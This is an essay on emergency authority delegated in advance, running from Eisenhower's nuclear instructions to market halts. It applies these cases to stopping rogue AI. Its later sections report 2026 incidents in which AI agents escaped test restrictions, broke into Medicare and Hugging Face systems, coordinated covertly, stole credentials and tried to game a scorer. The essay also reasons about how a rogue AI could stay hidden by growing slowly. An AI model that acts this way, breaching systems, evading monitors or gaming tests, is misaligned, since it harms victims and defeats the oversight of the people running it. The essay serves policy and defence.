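In the 1950s American planners feared that a Soviet attack could kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised officials to draft advance instructions, and he approved them in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Revisions continued until May 1960, so officials spent three years working out instructions for decisions that commanders might have had only minutes to make.

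According to Burr (2001), who edited a later set of declassified documents, a few top commanders could use nuclear weapons if Soviet or Chinese forces made a major attack on the United States or on a major American force abroad. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. They could use the weapons only if they had no time or no means to consult the president, and the permission lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor.

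Eisenhower worried about unauthorised use. He tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and said that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* refers to a set procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack on the United States, and instructs the commander to warn his manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so this safeguard lost value as missiles joined the bombers.

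Eisenhower's terms required both an attack and a loss of contact with the president, which gave some protection against false alarms. In November 1979 a training scenario made NORAD's computers show a large Soviet missile attack, and officers needed several minutes to confirm that it was false. Under Eisenhower's terms, such a warning would not have been enough for commanders to act on their own authority while they could still reach the president.

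The conditions for using this authority were much looser overseas. According to Burr, the commander in Europe could have answered an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this because he expected the Soviets to avoid a war that would destroy them. He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. This secrecy limited misuse, but it also prevented outside review. The public did not learn of the instructions until the early 1980s.

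No commander ever used the nuclear strike authority that Eisenhower delegated, so we can't tell whether the safeguards would have worked. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* that the documents suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force. Lin (2022) writes in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* that people now generally regard such delegation as a bad idea.

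### Self-defence at sea

Self-defense is a much more ordinary case of authority delegated in advance. The American standing rules of engagement, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give every unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", so a captain under fire does not need approval from Washington. A hostile act is fairly clear once somebody has fired, but to judge intent the captain has to predict what the other side will do.

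Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within 14 months. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The captain had authority to defend his ship, but the crew did not fire. The United States then revised its rules in the region to stress that captains did not have to be hit before they fired.

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. The Navy's inquiry found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. More time might have let the crew resolve the contradiction, but the captain believed he could lose the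 ship if he waited. The revised rules may have made him readier to fire, though the gunfight and the crew's false reports would have had the same effect.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar to its missiles. Crews can define a threat in advance by entering conditions, and can choose how much Aegis does on its own. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets the conditions unless someone stops it. The Navy intended that mode for missile attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. A person on the *Vincennes* made the decision to fire, so the disaster is evidence about hurried judgement, not automatic fire. Automatic fire could have spared the airliner or hit it sooner, depending on the conditions the crew had entered.

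### Patriot in Iraq

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet, according to FlightGlobal.

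The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there could have been millions of occasions for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If a unit misclassified one observation in a million, three million observations would produce about three mistakes. (The error rate is illustrative.)

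The loss of a British Tornado on 22 March shows that a crew can follow an advance permission exactly and still kill the wrong people. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew saw what looked like an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. All the criteria were met, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

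Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed, that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too wide, and that the rules of engagement were not robust enough. The people who set those criteria and rules had therefore made part of the mistake before the war. FlightGlobal adds that some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the crew was less likely to get a warning from elsewhere.

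The Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need automation. The right mode therefore depends on how much friendly traffic there is, and an agency whose AI tool monitors mostly innocent servers is in much the same position as Patriot in 2003.

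### Faster approval for cyber operations

Until 2018, American forces needed the president's approval for offensive or defensive cyber operations outside the country's own networks, according to C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019). Lin writes that the earlier process required agreement among several departments, including State and Defense. In August 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let him delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations. The memorandum is classified, but the Washington Post, quoted in PJ Media (2018), reported that it covers actions that would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm.

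The public evidence that the memorandum increased the pace of operations comes mainly from officials. One told reporters in April 2019 that he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years "on less than two fingers", and that there had been many more since August 2018, but he declined to give a number. Lawfare found the low figure implausible, because Cyber Command was already known to have operated against the Islamic State. The memorandum was also not the only likely cause of an increase. Congress changed the law in 2018 to treat secret cyber operations as a traditional military activity, and Cyber Command had gained experience.

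Running more operations does not necessarily make them better. The chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber strategy, wrote that commanders had "reportedly" used the new powers with great effect against Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections. But the chairs were defending the policy against proposed restrictions, and the operations are mostly secret.

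Faster approval left out people who had reasons to object. Cyber operations often pass through private computers in other countries, and the memorandum largely kept the State Department from telling those countries, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. Lin cites a 2022 report that the Pentagon could override the State Department's objections without the White House knowing. The Biden administration planned to make the Pentagon explain its reasons to both the State Department and the White House. Review after the fact was also weak at first because Congress did not see the memorandum for over a year, MeriTalk reported.

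Lin would sort operations by their possible consequences. Most have small effects and don't need to go to the president, but any that could affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons should.

A memorandum of 12 August 2026 gives much less advance permission. It creates a programme for vetted American companies to attack the computers of foreign criminal organisations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026), officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve any likely to cause death or serious injury. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026), a company must also stop immediately if it hits American infrastructure by mistake. The programme would therefore be of little use against an AI system spreading through American servers.

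### Stopping trades

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software traded too fast and nobody had clear instructions for stopping it. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading opened, that server ran old code that kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

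Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic stop enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average pace at which those positions grew, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

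Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the faulty old code too. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would not have required the engineers to know what was wrong.

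American stock exchanges have a rule, set in advance, for halting trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The shorter halts do not apply late in the afternoon. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and no official had to decide each time whether the fall was serious enough.

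A working group from the securities industry concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. But the index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, and nobody knows how it would have moved without a halt.

Some economists think these rules can cause the sales they are meant to interrupt, because investors who fear a halt may sell before it comes. They call this the magnet effect. In the model in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Hui Chen and colleagues, prices fall and volatility rises as the market approaches the threshold. The working group found no significant sign of the effect in March 2020.

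China's experience looks more like the model. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry. On 7 January the market fell past 7% within minutes of reopening after the pause, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The market was falling for other reasons too, so the rule may have worsened the panic without starting it.

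### When advance permission works

Advance permission seems to work best when the trigger needs little interpretation. Anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7%, while "hostile intent" depends on a captain's reading of another pilot. But a clear trigger can still be wrong, as when the Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria because they were too broad.

Delegating authority in advance also works better when people can undo the action. Traders can resume after a 15-minute halt, and Knight could have reconnected its system after finding the fault. Nobody can undo a missile launch, but delegating an irreversible action can still be justified if the harm from waiting would be just as irreversible. That is why Patriot units did not have to consult Washington about each of the nine Iraqi missiles.

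A narrow scope limits the harm when the trigger is mistaken. Eisenhower's instructions allowed only a few people to act but did not narrowly limit what they could destroy. NSPM-13 reportedly limits the effects as well. The market halts cover every American stock exchange but are short. An institution can limit who may act, what they may target and for how long, and some of these limits can be stricter than others.

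These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, chosen partly because something dramatic happened. The record includes few of the thousands of captains who correctly decided not to fire.

### An order to disconnect a data centre

A standing order to disconnect a data centre on suspicion of a rogue AI is a hard test of delegating authority in advance, because the trigger is uncertain and the scope can be large. A tool that monitors 1,000 data centres and raises one false alarm per centre every 10,000 days would produce about 36 false alarms a year. If one real escape occurs each year and the tool catches 90% of them, about one alarm in 42 would be genuine.

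If each disconnection costs $5 million, the order costs about $208 million for every real escape it catches. It is worthwhile only if disconnecting the centre prevents more damage than that on average. Disconnecting one segment of a network at a cost of $50,000 would lower the figure to about $2 million. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

A second check could help even more. If an independent test wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms and recognises 90% of the real escapes, about 69% of the remaining alarms are genuine, and the cost per real escape caught falls to roughly $7 million, even for whole data centres. However, the agency now misses 19% of escapes instead of 10%. The tests must also be independent, because two tools that read the same faulty log will tend to make the same mistake.

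An adversary can also cause false alarms deliberately. It could forge convincing traces of an escaped AI and get a hospital's data centre disconnected without breaking into the hospital. A daily cap on disconnections would limit this damage, but the adversary could use up the cap with decoys and then move the real copies of the AI. Keeping the trigger secret would make forgery harder but would prevent outside review, which Eisenhower's instructions also lacked. Officials might cancel the order after enough damaging false alarms, as China's regulators did with their trading halts.

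A reasonable version would let a duty officer isolate a small segment for 30 minutes, long enough for staff to phone the owner and examine the evidence. Extending the isolation or cutting off the whole centre would require a senior official's approval. Isolation also preserves evidence that deleting the software would destroy. But a segment can include systems that keep patients alive, so someone has to identify those systems beforehand. The agency needs advance permission most if the copies spread in minutes or if the normal approval takes days.

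### Existing powers to halt AI systems

The American government already has a power of this kind over its own civilian networks, where CISA can issue emergency directives requiring agencies to disconnect a dangerous product. On 13 December 2020 it gave them until noon the next day to disconnect the compromised SolarWinds software. The order took less than a day to carry out, but the intruders had been distributing their malicious update since March, so most of the delay was in detecting the intrusion. Such a directive could cover an AI tool inside an agency, but not the private servers in the opening case.

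Powers over private AI developers are slower or weaker. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission would normally gather information and evaluate the model first. Withdrawing a model from sale does not stop copies already running elsewhere.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could speed up detection, but the act does not give the state the power to shut down a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely.

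Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let a minister direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security. The minister would still have to decide during a crisis whether to issue a direction, unless officials had agreed the conditions for one beforehand.

The authority that can be used fastest may already exist in private contracts. Cloud providers' standard terms commonly let them suspend a customer whose account threatens others' security, without waiting for a court or regulator. An agency could agree with the main providers in advance what evidence it will send, who will answer the phone at night and who will pay if the suspicion is wrong. Settling who pays would give a provider less reason to wait for more evidence before acting.

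## AI incidents and crisis exercises

A standing agreement with a cloud provider helps only after somebody has noticed the rogue system. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers during training and tests. Their developers had not authorised this, and some developers took weeks or months to find out. The agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks rather than to gain power, but these incidents are the closest real events to the opening case.

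### When the agents acted and when people found out

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. On 18 June the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and gained enough access to write files to its server. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after that, by writing to a general public inbox at the agency that runs the portal. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

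| Incident | Action | Discovery by the developer | Containment | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | – | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack faded on 12–13 July; OpenAI began stopping test runs on 19 July | 20 July, after the victim had found the intrusion itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
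| Several organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 21–30 July | – | – | 30 July, with one more case later |
| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | – | By 25 September |

(A dash marks a date that the accounts behind the table do not give.)

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. The search took no more than nine days and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest case had probably gone unnoticed for at least 11 weeks.

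OpenAI responded much faster in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and published a report within five days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This incident was less serious than a break-in, and by then OpenAI's staff were looking for such behaviour.

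The table is almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' past activity, and Stone reports that the company has found attempted intrusions at several other sites, including American government sites.

### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the incident documented in the most detail. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, so some appear to be impossible. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat.

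METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with the research group Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

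OpenAI's technical report of August gives these dates:

- **26 May.** Agents reach the internet through an internal service that should only supply them with software. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run.
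- **5 July.** The agents' heavy traffic has crashed the service. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, take it offline and rebuild it.
- **7 July.** The tests resume. Early the next day, agents are on the internet again.
- **11–13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data.
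- **19 July.** A new alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents that are attacking OpenAI's own systems.
- **20 July.** The two companies compare stolen credentials and realise that they may be investigating the same attack.

The victim noticed the attack before the developer did, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. It needed nobody's permission to act on them, because it owned the servers and had started the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, its staff knew which test was responsible for the activity but did not understand its significance. Suspicious network traffic is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the message board.

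The inquiries into 11 September and Katrina found that facts had not reached the offices that needed them, and the same problem arose after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, but the two teams did not compare their evidence until four days after the public announcement. A wrong guess about the attacker during those days could have been dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

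OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. On 27 June the staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the 30-minute rule would have favoured stopping, provided the alert had counted as urgent. OpenAI also claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what to look for.

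### What stopped them

Nobody has fully explained why the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR reports that it wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but does not know why so many stopped then. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaw that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. We can't tell how long the agents would have stayed if their runs had continued.

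OpenAI deliberately ended the later attack on its own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took over a host machine and created an administrator account. They also solved one of the hacking tasks OpenAI had set, three minutes before the shutdown began.

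The clean-up took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they reported having shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but six days later they found one more version running.

At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control of several clusters in under 13 hours. A response within five and a half hours could have prevented much of that, if anyone had recognized the incident when it began.

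### The defenders' own AI

Hugging Face used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion. Language models sorted its security alerts, and other AI agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says this took hours instead of days, although it had no team working without AI for comparison.

Hugging Face lost some of that advantage at the start. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

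A company can switch to another AI model in an afternoon if its managers agree. A government agency would probably need a new authority to operate for the substitute, and a Chinese model might never get one. The agency can avoid this delay by testing its approved AI on records of real attacks and getting a second model approved before an incident.

AI also helped with the later investigations, but the results were mixed. METR's team had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Even so, it covered only about one week of the activity it was investigating.

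### What slows a rogue AI system

A rogue system can act without waiting for approval, but it has delays of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could end their runs without finding every machine they had broken into. This dependence is probably the strongest limit on a rogue system until it copies its model onto outside machines. The limit also doesn't apply if an attacker starts with a model that anyone can download.

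A system that does leave needs computers. If each copy runs on a server that rents for an illustrative $20 an hour, and ten copies double every two days, as in the earlier example, the first 14 days cost about $1.8 million. The system could steal the computing power instead, but each theft gives an owner a chance to notice. If each stolen server has a 1% chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance that at least one owner notices is 63% after 100 thefts. To stay hidden, a system may therefore have to grow slowly.

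Traffic from the agents at OpenAI crashed the service on 4 July, which exposed them. But staff then repaired the service and restarted the tests, so discovering a rogue system slows it only if people act on the discovery.

Agents can also waste time. Within hours of setting up their message board, these agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They didn't use those answers because they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents spent days attacking Hugging Face partly because of a false belief, which Boyd would have called bad orientation.

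The agents developed something like a bureaucracy. One handed out hundreds of assignments after complaining about duplicate efforts, and others used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering. On 13 July agents had an attack on OpenAI's software service ready at 03:06, but held it back until they received a signal from other agents. They carried it out at 08:46, five hours and 40 minutes later. OpenAI does not say how much of that time they spent waiting for the signal. According to War on the Rocks, some agents refused to take part in what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

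None of these limits is permanent, and better models may make fewer mistakes and coordinate with less effort. But OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards. In its later experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

### Crisis exercises

Officials can practise for an AI emergency. RAND, an American research institute, has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, in which players act as senior officials and must agree on advice for the president as a crisis unfolds. RAND has since applied the method to advanced AI. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, players acting as the president's main security advisers faced destructive cyberattacks of uncertain origin. The difficulty was working out who or what was behind the attacks, because a response such as threatening retaliation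 might deter a hostile state but is useless against an AI system that no state controls.

A live exercise can test defenders more directly. In June 1997, during an exercise called Eligible Receiver, National Security Agency hackers broke into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools, and the Pentagon discovered that nobody was clearly in charge of responding. Eight months later, real intruders entered military systems while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusion to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli. The Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks in December 1998, 18 months after the exercise had made the problem clear.

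A table-top game is weak evidence of how fast officials would act in a real crisis. Its designers decide how quickly the rogue AI moves, which largely determines whether the players can keep up. Players also face no real blame for a decision such as disconnecting a hospital. Running more games does not remove these problems. A 2024 paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI competition, but it relied on the experiences of the people who ran the game.

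The organisers of a crisis game usually begin by telling the players that something has happened. OpenAI's on-call staff had nobody to tell them that the alert of 27 June mattered. A more realistic exercise would hide one important alert among a thousand ordinary ones on a working day, then measure how long the alert took to reach someone who could act.

Exercises are better for finding practical gaps. If OpenAI and the Australian government had rehearsed a notification, they would probably have noticed that they hadn't agreed on a contact. Stone points out that OpenAI had staff and lobbyists in Australia who already knew how to reach ministers' offices.

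### Reporting within 24 hours

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting deadline modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a company would write down its argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

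The deadline would have made little difference to the longest delay in the Medicare portal case. The last two rows below add an illustrative case in which OpenAI discovers the intrusion after a week.

| Case | Days from entry to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Notice within 24 hours | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Discovery after a week | 7 | 30 | 37 |
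| Both changes | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Ortega's proposal would not have applied anyway, because it covers only publicly deployed systems and the agent was in an internal test. He notes that companies could in principle also write such arguments for internal use. The duty he proposes is also owed to an American agency, which would still have had to pass the warning on to Australia.

The deadline would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner either, since OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. If the 24 hours had started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due 13 days before the attack. But if every alert counted as a discovery, the agency would get more reports of harmless events than it could handle, while waiting until the company is sure would give it a reason not to look too closely. Requiring companies to search their agents' records every week or so would address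 the 54 days more directly, and Anthropic's search suggests that this is feasible.

Early reports will also be incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations into the causes of AI misbehaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could provide the basic facts sooner. Outsiders currently depend on the developer. War on the Rocks points out that outside scrutiny of the July attack began only after OpenAI had detected it and given its own account of it, and that OpenAI chose the period under review and supplied much of the data.

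Stone wants the law to require disclosure, partly because the developer holds almost all the evidence a victim needs. But companies may become less open if they are punished for what they disclose. METR's investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. A law could reduce the problem by penalising late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves.

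### Plans for containment

Notice of an incident is useful only if the recipient can act on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what governments could do once an AI system is outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as groups of agents whose interactions get out of control, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset. For a system that resists control, he recommends measures that officials escalate step by step, because the system will adapt to each one.

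The measures range from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and data centres, and in the worst case power supplies. Gruetzemacher argues that a system operating worldwide would depend on all of this infrastructure, so officials could contain it without having to outwit it. They would then have to eliminate the threat before switching everything back on, since dormant copies could restart. Shutting down power could kill people whose lives depend on medical equipment. He therefore wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and electricity for a shutdown. These preparations would also make officials more willing to order one.

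The attack on Hugging Face does not fit neatly into either category. Nobody planned the agents' cooperation, which makes it look like an accident, but they worked around each new barrier as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, but officials might lose hours deciding which plan applies. His framework also leaves out detection and verification, and he suggests a response should work even if both are poor. The incidents of 2026 give little support for that. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time from May on, but didn't because nobody in charge understood that it should.

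Rosenbacke and colleagues start from this gap between being able to stop a system and deciding to stop it. They argue that control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. They want each developer to publish the name of the person who can say no, the date the arrangement began, a figure that others can check, and whether anyone has used or tested the stop. Developers would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.

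They acknowledge that publishing a name does not stop anything by itself, and present it as a first step towards contracts and laws. The 27 June decision shows another weakness. The staff who advised against stopping may have had enough authority but misjudged the situation, and a named official with the same evidence could have made the same mistake. Requiring that official to record the reasons, and letting an independent colleague challenge them, might have helped.

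American lawmakers have proposed related powers. One bill would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch, and another would make them report safety incidents, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). An expert report commissioned by California's governor proposes letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give agencies six months to publish safety standards. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the hacking tasks AI can complete would more than double in length in that time.

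Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. This would limit the regulator's delay. The default could be badly suited to the AI systems of the day, but the agency could replace it by finishing its own rules.
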